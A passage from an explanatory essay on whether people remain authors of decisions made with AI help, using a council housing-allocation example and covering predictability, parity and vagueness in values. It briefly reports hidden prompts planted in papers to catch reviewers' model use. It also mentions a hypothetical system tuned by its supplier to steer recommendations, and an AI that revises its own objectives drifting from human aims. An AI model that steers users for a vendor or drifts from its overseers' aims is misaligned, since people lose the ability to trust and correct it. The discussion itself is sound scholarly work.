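The contrast between AI and responsible adults has also become less sharp since 2017. A language model can explain a points scale, defend it against criticism and revise it when the criticism is good. But a family cannot appeal against the model, claim compensation from it or vote it out of office, so someone at the council still has to answer to the family.

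### Four tests for the housing policy

These accounts suggest four tests of whether a person is the author of a decision that AI helped make, though none of the philosophers proposed this list. A person can pass some tests and fail others.

- *Aim*: did the person set the aim, or make it their own? This draws on Frankfurt.
- *Reasons*: do they grasp the reasons for the decision, as Moran's account of deliberation requires?
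- *Alternative*: did they have a live alternative, as Raz would ask?
- *Answer*: can they answer for the result, as Nyholm's responsible agents can?

The policy's broad aim, to house people by need, came from the council and predates the software. It is harder to say who set "medical urgency" as an aim, because the officer had no view about it until the system proposed it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that help normally presupposes a task, preference or plan, but that many important decisions begin before the person has settled on one. A person can set an aim without having thought of it first; otherwise nobody could learn a better aim from someone else. The officer has set the aim if they can say what the rule is for and connect it to something they care about, such as getting children out of homes that make them ill, but not if they can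 say only that the draft looked thorough.

Putting numbers on the draft helps test whether the officer understands the reasons. Suppose it gives 5 points for each year of waiting, 10 for overcrowding and 35 for an illness that bad housing makes worse. The family that has waited six years in overcrowded rooms gets 40 points. The family with the asthmatic child, which has waited two years, gets 45 and is offered the flat. If illness were worth 29 points, the flat would go to the other family. The officer therefore needs a reason why an illness should count for as much as seven years of waiting rather than less than six. *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses AI as an aid to human thinking, describes a person who defers to an AI adviser on weighty moral choices and can only repeat the rationale it gave. An officer in that position could not answer a family's questions about that rationale.

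The officer was free to reject every draft, but that is weak evidence that the decision was their own. According to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), having the final choice about whether to use an AI's output does not in itself give a person control over what the AI goes on to do. A live alternative is one that the officer understood, had time to adopt, and knew would send some flats to different families. All four drafts used a points scale. The council could instead have sorted families into broad bands of need and, within each band, given priority to those who had waited longest. If nobody mentioned bands, the four drafts gave the officer less choice than they seemed to. But the officer's objection about large families did change the scale, which is good evidence that they could influence it.

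Answering for the result means explaining it to the overcrowded family, listening to their challenge and getting the policy corrected if they are right. The officer can do the explaining, but only the councillors can change the policy, so no one person may pass this test. A decision can still be a person's own if it turns out badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how AI use may disempower people, does not count an action as distorted by AI if the user weighed the advice against their own judgement and chose deliberately, even if the outcome was bad.

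The officer is probably an author of the rule on large families, since they saw the problem and had a reason for the change. Whether they are an author of "medical urgency" depends on what they could say about it if asked, and the text of the fourth draft would be the same either way.

### When influence produces the endorsement

An AI that suggests a rule can also make the officer like it. John Christman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), explains that this is a problem for Frankfurt because manipulation can shape people's judgements about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. If the system praised the medical rule in every draft, it may have produced the officer's approval as well as the rule. Requiring the officer to approve of their own approval only raises the same doubt about that second approval,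 and so on without end.

Christman and Alfred Mele responded that whether people are autonomous depends partly on how they came to be as they are. This suggests asking whether the officer would still accept the rule if they knew how the system had come to propose it. The officer probably would if the system had drawn on other councils' published policies, but might well not if the supplier also sold medical assessments and had tuned the system to recommend them.

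Considering history does not fully solve the problem, because earlier influences may have shaped how the officer reacts to the story. Some philosophers therefore also require that people form their desires and plans free of constraint by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under this requirement, a person who freely chooses a life under someone else's authority, as a monk might, would not count as autonomous, so the concept would favor some ways of living over others.

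Human advisers raise the same worries. A persuasive consultant can flatter an officer, hide a financial interest or mention only one kind of scale, and *AI as IA* concludes that the considerations of autonomy are the same for human and AI advisers. This seems right for one officer's authorship of a decision, because if the officer has tested a good reason, it does not matter who or what supplied it. But a popular AI model may nudge hundreds of councils towards the same rule, whereas a consultant advises only a few. *AI as IA* also mentions Lara and Deckers's proposal for a "Socratic" adviser, which would prod people into working out sounder views for themselves. An officer can get some of this from an ordinary model by asking it for the best case against the rule it has just proposed.

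### Judgments that nobody owns

After enough rounds of suggestion and revision, it may be impossible to separate a person's contribution from the AI's. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls this "contribution dissolution". A person may write every sentence of a text whose central idea came from an AI, or an AI may write nearly all of it while carrying out the person's plan. Ye worries that a judgment may then affect people even though no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it.

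Rules about AI use often miss such cases. In 2026 ICML, a large machine-learning conference, banned reviewers in one track from using language models and let those in another use them to understand papers and polish the wording of their reviews. It used hidden prompts to catch violations of the ban and then rejected hundreds of submissions. But detecting that a reviewer used a model does not reveal what they used it for. Ye argues that a reviewer may properly submit a criticism that a model generated, provided they have assessed it independently, agree with it and can defend it from their own understanding of the paper. A record of who suggested what cannot show whether the reviewer meets these conditions.

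Journalists can have the opposite problem of losing credit for work they fully stand behind. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness. This secrecy keeps colleagues from working out together which uses hand editorial judgement to AI and which are harmless. Ye therefore wants institutions to let people disclose AI help without an automatic penalty.

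The main proposal is "judgment ownership checkpoints". An institution picks the judgments that matter most, and for each one someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. Nobody has to keep every prompt or work out who contributed which phrase. The council might set checkpoints for the weight of illness, the definition of "medical urgency" and the treatment of large families, but not for the wording. Different people could own different judgments, which suits a policy that an officer drafts and councillors adopt.

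Ye supports the proposal with illustrative cases but no trial, and a busy officer could easily complete a checkpoint without thinking. The council could make the checkpoint harder to fake by having a colleague question the officer while the software is closed. The colleague might ask which of the two families would get the flat if an illness earned 29 points, and why an illness should not earn that many.

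## Arguments that human choice cannot be predicted or computed

A colleague who knows the officer well could predict many of the officer's answers, and software trained on the officer's past decisions might predict more. If software could predict every choice the officer would make, the council might be tempted to act on the predictions and do without the officer. One argument against this is that human choice cannot be predicted or computed.

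The most famous version of this argument comes from Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *Notes from Underground* (1864). Its narrator, a bitter retired civil servant known as the Underground Man, imagines that science has discovered the laws of human desire and listed every future action in a table, like a table of logarithms. He expects people to rebel by choosing something stupid or harmful, just to prove that they are not piano keys for the laws of nature to play. If the table could include this rebellion too, he says, people would go mad on purpose.

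The Underground Man believes that people can defy any prediction of what they will do, and that their choices matter because the choices are their own. Philosophers have argued for the first belief from explicit premises, but their arguments do much less to support the second.

### Forecasts that the chooser can read

Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, published his argument in the journal *Mind* in 1960. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, restated it for a general audience. Applied to the housing officer, it runs as follows:

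1. Suppose the officer's brain is a machine, and a scientist knows its state completely and can calculate what it will do next.
2. Whatever the officer believes corresponds to the physical state of some part of the brain, so a new belief changes that part.
3. The scientist writes down the present state of that part and the choice that will follow from it.
4. If the officer reads this and believes it, that part of the brain changes. The description is now out of date, and the forecast has lost its basis.
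5. The scientist could instead forecast what the officer will do after reading the forecast. But a forecast that comes true only if the officer believes it would not have been true if the officer had rejected it.
6. So no forecast exists that the officer would be right to accept and wrong to reject, whatever they decide.

A forecast of an eclipse differs from a forecast of a human choice in that anyone who accepts the astronomical data and theory must accept the date "whether one likes it or not", as MacKay put it in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970).

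In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay used the example of choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Someone who hears that they are about to choose porridge can reconsider, but an imminent sneeze will come whatever anyone announces. MacKay thought this difference separates voluntary from involuntary actions. A scientist who tried to adjust a forecast for the effect of announcing it would also have to adjust for the effect of that adjustment, and so on without end. MacKay credited this point to Karl Popper.

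MacKay's argument allows for correct predictions of a person's choices if the person never learns of them. If the brain is a machine, a scientist could correctly forecast what someone will choose for breakfast by keeping the forecast secret. Someone who saw the forecast could prove it wrong by choosing something else. MacKay could accept secret forecasts because he wanted to show that people could be responsible for their choices even if their brains were machines. His argument therefore offers no protection against software that forecasts a military officer's decision and never shows the officer the forecast.

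It is also unclear how much the officer gains from being free to reject a forecast. Suppose the scientist predicts that the officer will offer the flat to the only family left on the list, and the officer reads the forecast, believes it and makes the offer. MacKay can say that the forecast would have been false if the officer had rejected it and acted differently. But if the brain is a machine, the scientist can also work out that the officer will accept the forecast.

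### The contrary agent

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that even a secret forecast can fail. He described an agent who wants above all to avoid doing what a predictor expects. If two acts are worth 4 and 7 to the agent when expected, surprising the predictor must add more than 3 to make the worse act, done as a surprise, worth more than the better act done as expected. Scriven thought people are often in this position in cards, business, love and war.

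The agent also has all the predictor's information, and enough time and computing power to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that the agent will take a particular option, the agent works this out and takes a different one, which makes the forecast false. The information must therefore imply either a false forecast or none. Keeping the forecast secret does not help the predictor, because the agent can calculate it without being told.

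An agent with two options could also toss a coin, and the predictor would then be right about half the time. Scriven makes a stronger claim about his agent, that a predictor may guess its choice correctly but can have no good grounds for any forecast.

Scriven proposed an experiment to answer the objection that nobody could defy a forecast based on complete knowledge of them. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching the forecast an all-knowing psychologist would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied such a forecast at least once.

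Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the agent trying to avoid the predicted choice can both finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, the failure shows only that this predictor was too slow. If the agent runs out of time, the agent does not know which option to avoid. But each has to work out where the other's calculations will lead, so the more one has to calculate, the more the other does too.

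Suppose a predictor needs at least ten more steps than an agent has in order to forecast the agent's choice, and the agent needs at least ten more than the predictor has in order to escape the forecast. A predictor with 1,000 steps can then forecast an agent with 900, but an agent with 1,100 can escape that predictor. The two cannot both succeed, because each would need more steps than the other.

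Lewis and Richardson explain why the flaw in Scriven's argument is easy to miss. Scriven needed an agent that could escape every possible predictor. For any given predictor, there could be an agent powerful enough to escape it, but a more powerful predictor could then forecast that agent. An agent with unlimited power to calculate would meet Scriven's requirement, but it might have to calculate forever.

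Scriven's conditions would also rarely hold between an officer and a large AI system, because the officer would need all the data the system had about them and would have to repeat its calculations before deciding. Scriven accepted that a predictor can succeed when the agent is wrong about what the predictor knows.

### A lamp that does the opposite

If the predictor has to reveal its forecast at a fixed time before the act, its speed no longer matters. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces this version to two conditions. Let F be the forecast and A the act, each either yes or no. The predictor needs F = A, but the agent makes sure that A = not-F. Together these give F = not-F, which has no solution however much the predictor knows.

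Neither condition requires a person. An engineer could wire a lamp to a control panel so that entering the forecast "on" leaves the lamp dark and entering "off" lights it. Every forecast entered on the panel would then be wrong. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a similar box with a red light and a green one, and points out that ordinary deterministic physics allows people to build it.

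The lamp is easy to predict as long as the forecast is not entered on its panel. An onlooker who sees the forecaster enter "on" knows that the lamp will stay dark. The forecaster knows this too, and could write the correct answer on a notepad but not enter it on the panel. Rummens and Cuypers therefore deny that the paradox is direct evidence of free human agency. They conjecture, however, that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over forecasts they are shown. The lamp lacks this control because it can only act against the forecast.

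Determinism, the view that the past fixes the future, does not guarantee that anyone inside the world can foresee everything in it. Ismael explains that past events fix a future event only if nothing else exists that could interfere. A forecaster who is part of the world can keep collecting facts forever without being able to establish that none are missing.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

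Most people respond to forecasts less rigidly than the lamp. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (in a paper on election forecasts) showed that a forecaster can sometimes adjust a public forecast for its own effect so that it still comes true.

Suppose the officer leans towards the family with the asthmatic child but dislikes being predictable. If someone announces a chance p that the officer will choose this family, the true chance becomes 0.8 − 0.5p. Announcing 0.8 would be a mistake, because the true chance would fall to 0.4. The announcement is correct only if

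p = 0.8 − 0.5p

which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If the forecaster announces this number, the officer reacts to it and the number is still right.

The example also shows that an endless regress need not make a forecast impossible. A forecaster who started at 0.8 and kept correcting for the officer's reaction would get 0.4, then 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525, approaching 0.533. The corrections never end, but the forecaster can find their limit directly by solving the equation.

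A fixed point is a predicted chance that stays correct after it is announced. One must exist if the true chance changes without jumps as the announced chance changes. On a graph of the true chance against the announced chance, the curve starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

A strict yes-or-no contrarian's chance of acting jumps when the announced chance reaches one half. The contrarian is certain to act if the announced chance is below one half and certain not to act otherwise. The true chance is therefore always 0 or 1 and never matches the announced one.

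Scriven objected to Simon that real elections may contain a jump like this. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but supporters who make up 5% of the electorate would desert if a forecast showed the candidate winning. The candidate would get 47% if the forecast were above 50%, and 52% if it were 50% or below, because nobody would desert, so no published forecast can be right.

Scriven also claimed that his agent could defeat probabilistic forecasts as easily as forecasts of single acts. If the predictor expects the agent to choose from a given half of the options r% of the time, the agent can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time. But this rule has a fixed point at r = 50, so a predictor who says 50% will be right, although that forecast is of little use in predicting the agent's next choice.

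Fink made a similar reply to MacKay in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. If a forecast can include its own effect on the person who reads it, it may be true for everybody, and someone who has not yet read it merely lacks some knowledge. Fink calls this a fallible intuition. The fixed-point result supports it for people whose responses change smoothly, but the contrarian is a counterexample.

### Choices and the halting problem

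Seth Lloyd, a physicist who works on quantum computing, made a different argument in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012). He based it on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever.

The proof works much like the lamp. Suppose a program could always predict correctly whether any given program will finish or run for ever. A programmer could use it to write a second program that gets the first program's prediction about itself and does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is "finish" and finishing if it is "run for ever". The prediction is wrong either way, so no program can always predict correctly.

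Lloyd argued that step-by-step reasoning towards a decision can in principle include any computation that a computer could perform. No general method can therefore work out, from the rules and facts that reasoners start with, what every one of them will decide or whether they will decide at all. Reasoners usually can't predict their own decisions either, and have to go through the reasoning to find out where it leads. Lloyd suggested that this is why people feel free, even if physics determines all their decisions.

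The argument from Turing's theorem relies on deciding being a kind of computation, so it cannot show that human choice is more than computation. It applies equally to a suitably programmed machine. The theorem also rules out only a method that can predict every program, and many individual programs are easy to predict.

A deadline removes the difficulty in principle. If the officer has to decide within a million steps of reasoning, a forecaster who can copy the reasoning can run the copy for that many steps and see the result. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) makes a related point about proofs that some questions about models of physical systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them all. These proofs rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision, and nobody has shown that nature contains the kind of infinity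 they require.

### Unpredictable, intractable and uncomputable

A choice is *unpredictable* to a forecaster who cannot know it in advance. A problem is *intractable* if some procedure would solve it but would take far too much time or memory. It is *uncomputable* if no procedure gives the right answer in every case. The table shows how one of these can hold without another.

| Example | Can anyone forecast the result? | Can a program work it out? |
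|---|---|---|
| The contrary lamp | Yes, except by entering the forecast on its panel | Yes, at once |
| A single random event in quantum physics | Only its chances, on the standard view | Only its chances, on the standard view |
| The result of a perfectly played game of chess | Not at present | Yes in principle, but there are far too many positions to check |
| Whether a program will finish | For many programs | No single program can do it for all |

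A colleague might be unable to predict the officer's choice between the two families only because the colleague has not read the files, which would not make the choice intractable, let alone uncomputable. The choice may also be hard to predict because the options are on a par or because the officer's desires change along the way, but these raise separate questions about what a formula for desire would have to contain. Experiments are needed to determine how well models trained on human choices can predict new ones.

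### Deciding what is relevant

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that living things have to work out what matters in a situation before they compare options, and that no algorithm can completely capture how they do it. They attribute this ability to every organism, from bacteria to humans.

One argument that human choice cannot be computed uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world, because its rules define every possible position and move. Organisms live in a large world, where signals are ambiguous and new situations keep arising. On this view, an algorithm always works in a small world, because it handles only symbols and rules that someone has already defined.

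The housing software, for example, receives data on illness, overcrowding and waiting time. An officer who visits the overcrowded family may notice that the grandmother can no longer manage the stairs, which matters because the empty flat is on the ground floor. The software has no field for this, and the officer had not gone there to check the stairs.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that something is relevant to an organism because it helps or hinders the organism's goals, and ultimately because the organism can die. A machine, they argue, has only the purposes that people give it. They also say that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it continually shape one another, so none of them can serve as a fixed starting point for a calculation.

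Computationalists, who regard thinking as a kind of computation, argue among other things that fixed rules at the lowest level do not determine what a program can notice. A language model performs arithmetic, but if the officer gave it notes from the visit, it could well identify the stairs as important, even though nobody had written a rule about stairs. Jaeger and colleagues would regard this as mimicry, but good mimicry would be enough to forecast the officer's choice.

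Jaeger and colleagues themselves distinguish between simulating a process and claiming that the process is a computation. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands illustrate the difference with the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. Engineers can calculate what the governor will do, even though it performs no calculations. Similarly, a computer might be able to predict what the officer will find relevant even if the officer's brain is not a computer.

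Mutual dependence also does not put a process beyond algorithms. In the fixed-point example, the announced chance and the true chance depend on each other, and simple arithmetic gives the pair of values that is consistent. Jaeger and colleagues need the stronger claim that nobody can specify in advance everything that might come to matter. A computationalist can reply that a learning program does not need a complete list in advance either.

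Some computationalists argue that a computer could in principle simulate everything the brain does, because it could simulate any physical process. This claim extends the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that nobody can prove even the original thesis, because the idea of a step-by-step procedure is partly intuitive. However, every general model of computation so far has turned out to have the same power. They think researchers should seriously examine whether life and cognition go beyond what a Turing machine can do.

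The question remains open, but the argument from goals is weaker than it looks. Being mortal may help explain why the officer cares about a sick child, but a program might still be able to work out what a caring officer would notice.

### Forecasting one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people cannot predict their own decision while they are making it. In 1977 Spohn proposed that a theory of decision should not assign probabilities to the options a person is choosing between. Levi summed up his view in the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction".

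One argument concerns bets, which philosophers often use to measure how likely a person thinks something is. Suppose someone choosing breakfast can buy a ticket for £9 that pays £10 if they have porridge. They can buy the ticket and then guarantee the £10 by having porridge. Buying it therefore doesn't show that they thought porridge was 90% likely, and it gives them a new reason to have porridge.

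Levi also argued that an option must be something the person regards as a real possibility. If the officer is certain they will choose rationally, and has worked out which choice is rational, they must also be certain they will not choose anything else. The alternatives are then no longer options, and the officer has nothing left to decide.

Kapitan describes the philosopher Richard Taylor's related view that people who deliberate must assume that what they do is up to them. Fink similarly thinks that people cannot know the result of a decision while they are making it, because if they knew, they would already have decided.

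Critics argue that people can make some kinds of predictions about their own choices while deliberating. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) argued that the problem with bets does not show that people lack probabilities for their own options. James Joyce (2002) held that people can have beliefs, while they deliberate, about what they will do. These beliefs do not have to follow the evidence of past behaviour, because the decision itself can make them true. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek examined and rejected a wide range of arguments that deliberation excludes self-prediction.

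The critics' case is stronger when people are not certain what they will choose. An officer may think it 80% likely that they will choose the family with the asthmatic child and still read the other family's file fairly. It is harder to deliberate when certain of the choice, though Fink suggests that a person who knew what they would choose could stop thinking about it for a while and go back to weighing the reasons. He admits that this might seem "a little schizophrenic".

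An officer who can forecast their own choice still has to make it. Moran's distinction between discovering an intention and forming one implies that the forecast gives the officer no reason to prefer either family.

### Prediction and authority

Even if people are unpredictable, it does not follow that they should make the decisions. The contrary lamp does the opposite of every forecast entered, but the person at the panel controls it completely and can light it by entering "off". Similarly, if the Underground Man always does the opposite of what the table lists, whoever prints the table can make him do anything by listing the reverse.

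Randomness would not give people more control over what they choose. MacKay thought that random events in the brain might bring new ideas to mind but would make people feel less in control and less responsible for their choices. Fink calls a choice that depends on chance at a critical point "a model of diminished responsibility". An officer who allocated flats by tossing a coin would be hard to predict, but the losing family would have good reason to complain.

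People can also be very predictable while fully in control. Anyone who knows an honest officer can predict that the officer will refuse a bribe, and the refusal is still the officer's own choice. Under the tracking condition, a decision should change when the relevant reasons and facts change, so someone who knows those reasons and facts should often be able to predict what a good decision-maker will do.

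*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) defines free will without reference to unpredictability. An agent has free will if it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those states. List thinks AI systems could meet these conditions. If so, free will does not reliably separate people from machines, and it does not settle who may allocate a council's flats. The officer may do so because the council gave them the job and can hold them to account for how they do it.

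A forecast, however accurate, does not transfer that authority. Software might correctly predict how every councillor will vote on the points scale, but the scale would not become policy until they voted. The councillors could decide the forecasts are good enough to let the software set the scale in future, and they would then have to answer for that decision.

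## Arguments that desires and values cannot be written as a formula

When councillors vote for a points scale, they turn what they care about into arithmetic. The draft scale gives 5 points for a year of waiting, 10 for overcrowding and 35 for illness, so every application has a total and software can rank any two families.

Many economists and AI researchers assume that a person's aims can be written as a single function u, which gives every option a number. The person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). The numbers only have to put the options in the right order, and need not measure pleasure or any other feeling. For a finite list of options, such a function exists whenever the person's preferences are complete and transitive. They are *complete* if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if someone who likes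 x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z.

Goodman (2021) explains in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning depends on the same assumption. To train a model, developers need an objective function, which scores the model's performance as a single number. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of systems that learn by trial and error, went further in his "reward hypothesis" that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. Assistance games also model the person as having a single reward function, which the robot has to discover.

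Waiting and asthma have no natural unit in common, but the function does not need one because it only has to rank the options correctly. A critic of this view has to find options that no set of numbers can rank correctly.

### A slightly stronger claim

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that such options are common. Suppose the officer has checked every fact about the two families and judges that neither has the better claim. Then it turns out that a clerk misdated one application, and the overcrowded family has waited six years and three months rather than six years. Chang's "small-improvement argument" applies as follows:

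1. The overcrowded family's original claim is neither better nor worse than the other family's.
2. With three more months of waiting, the overcrowded family's claim is better than it was.
3. Even so, it is not better than the other family's claim.
4. If the two original claims had been equal, anything better than one would have been better than the other. By steps 2 and 3, they were not equal.
5. So neither original claim was better, and they were not equal either.

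Of any two numbers, one is greater or they are equal. No function can therefore give these claims totals that match the officer's judgements.

The officer may have failed to see which claim is stronger. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, answers such an objection with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to the person eating. They taste both and find neither better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but they still don't find it better than the sorbet. They can hardly be ignorant of how the desserts taste to them, whereas the officer has no such authority over which family is in greater need. Chang replies that people can be certain enough of a judgement to act on it, just as they can be about having turned off the kitchen lights, but admits that this is harder when more is at stake. The argument is therefore less secure when applied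 to the officer's decision about the flat than to the choice of dessert.

Chang calls options like these "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Options tend to be on a par when they are very different in kind but roughly as good as each other overall. Parity differs from a close tie because improving one option need not make it better than the other. The corrected version of the overcrowded family's claim is better than the original, yet both versions are on a par with the other family's claim.

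Options are not on a par merely because they involve different values. Everyone knows that a lifetime's achievement contributes more to a good life than a slice of pie, even though nobody has a unit for comparing them.

Chang uses a "chaining argument" to show that such options are comparable at all. Mozart and Michelangelo seem hard to compare as artists, but Mozart was clearly better than a hopeless sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could run from the hopeless one up to Michelangelo. If one small improvement cannot make two artists incomparable, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough of them does. If "comparable" is a vague word, many harmless-looking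 steps can lead to a false conclusion. Even if Elson is right, the small-improvement argument still counts against the single function, since incomparable options cannot be put in order either.

### Committing to a reason

If neither option is better, a person still has to choose, and Chang thinks they can create a reason by committing to something. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the financial security of a legal career. Security already counted in favour of law, but the commitment gives them a further reason to choose law, which may then be the better choice for them. Someone else in the same position could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and neither person would be mistaken.

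Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't need anyone else to accept it, and the person can give it up a moment later. Chang's main model in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* is romantic love, where the commitment itself gives partners their special reasons to care for each other. People may also "drift", choosing an option because it is easy or pleases their parents, without committing to it. Chang gives law students as an example, and considers drifting rational too.

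This account suits choosing a career better than allocating council flats. The law student answers mainly to themselves, but if the officer commits to putting sick children first, the overcrowded family can reasonably ask why the officer's commitment should decide their case. The councillors are better placed to make that commitment, because they can debate it in public and apply it to everyone. They might then give illness 35 points to record their commitment, without believing that illness was worth exactly that much beforehand.

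### Machine learning objectives

Goodman applies parity to the design of hiring software meant to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and many conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified, and the software selects exactly those 80 people. It makes no errors about either sex, but it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. It is therefore fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if fairness means equal selection rates. It could satisfy both definitions only by ignoring whether people are qualified.

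Goodman concludes that some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before software can apply it. Delegating that choice to AI, he writes, is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". However, conflict between definitions does not show that they are on a par, because one may still be better than another for a particular purpose. The serious claim behind "impossible" is that a program cannot commit to a definition, though it could easily pick one at random. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise argue that fully autonomous robots cannot create reasons, a power on which Chang relies.

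Chang draws a more practical conclusion in *Human in the Loop!*, proposing that designers build machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when options are incomparable, but that when they are on a par, the options themselves never justify this. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she said that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that this distortion becomes misalignment when machines act on it at scale. A British government research grant now supports her attempt to design AI along these lines, according to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law. The project would make little sense if no algorithm could handle choices between options on a par.

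### Vagueness instead of parity

John Broome denies that these cases need a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. His *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* compares them to cases of colour. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple is definitely not, but for some colours between the red and the purple there is no definite answer. On one theory of vagueness, a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. In the case of the flat, some acceptable ways of weighing illness against waiting put one family first and some put the other first. Three extra months of waiting change the result on only a few of them, so there is still no definite answer, and the officer's judgements make sense without parity.

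In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone cannot rule out vagueness, and offers two further arguments. One is that people can settle a vague case, such as whether a man is bald, by agreeing to call him bald, but they cannot settle a hard choice this way. If they agree to call banking a better career than interior design, the person choosing still wants to know which career is better.

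The second argument concerns sequences of choices. In an example from wartime France, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. Broome imagines that the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain in order to stay, then accepts a more dangerous route the next day. Neither choice looks wrong, but he ends up with a worse option than the one he turned down. If vagueness explains why the choice is hard, every acceptable weighing makes at least one of his choices wrong, though there may be no answer as to which. Broome thinks this supports vagueness, because the student does seem to have gone wrong, while Chang thinks it counts against vagueness, because people facing hard choices should be free to change direction even if they end up worse off.

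Chang's answer is attractive for someone working out how to live. But a council has less freedom to change direction, because families who apply on different days are entitled to the same treatment.

Broome also concedes that an older argument of his fails in some cases. His "collapsing principle" says that if it is definitely false that X is redder than Y, but not definitely false that Y is redder than X, then Y is definitely redder than X. Elson's counterexample is his own taste in holidays. He prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no further difference. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely large if we compare it with Ireland, but definitely not large if we compare it with China.

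Neither side of this dispute gives much support to the idea of one correct points scale. If Broome is right, many scales are acceptable and no fact singles one out. The idea of a single correct scale is fully defensible only if one ranking is correct and people cannot tell which. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes that view as a minority position.

### Many scales at once

In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, the economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that, under otherwise standard assumptions, a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences in place of a single function. In a simple version, a person prefers x to y only when every function in the set ranks x higher.

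Suppose the councillors think any figure from 25 to 35 points for illness would be reasonable, and leave the rest of the scale unchanged. The family with the asthmatic child has 10 points for two years of waiting, so its total is between 35 and 45. The overcrowded family's total depends on how long it has waited.

| Overcrowded family's wait | Its points | Other family's points | Who ranks higher? |
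|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 30 | 35 to 45 | The other family, on every scale |
| 6 years | 40 | 35 to 45 | The scales disagree |
| 6 years 3 months | 41.25 | 35 to 45 | The scales disagree |
| 8 years | 50 | 35 to 45 | The overcrowded family, on every scale |

Three extra months do not settle the matter but two extra years do, so a spreadsheet can produce the pattern in Chang's argument. The exact rule matters only when the families tie on some scale. After seven years the overcrowded family has 45 points, which is more than the other family's total on every scale except the one that gives illness 35 points, where they tie. The rule used by Dubra and colleagues would rank the overcrowded family higher, since it does at least as well on every scale and better on some. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, studies sets of functions under a stricter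 rule, which ranks one option above another only if it scores higher on every function. Under that rule, the tie would leave the matter open.

Wang proposes building AI agents with several reward functions that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. If one option scores highest on all of them, the agent takes it. If different options score highest, the agent has found a hard choice. It could not identify hard choices just by looking for trade-offs, because preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake each have an advantage that the other lacks, but nobody finds that choice hard. Wang presents the design as a philosophical proposal and does not test it.

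The right set of functions would be hard to infer from data about past choices. Suppose someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. A system that has only the booking data cannot distinguish these cases. Asking people directly would help, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish options on a par from options they are indifferent between or unsure about.

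The council would also still have to justify setting the range for illness at 25 to 35, and decide what to do when the scales disagree. Chang would send those cases to a person. Wang thinks this is sensible when choices are rare and slow, but points out that a self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice to its passenger. The alternatives are to choose at random or to let the system revise its own objectives. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI revise its objectives the way people do, and Wang warns that such a system might drift away from human aims.

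### Values that change

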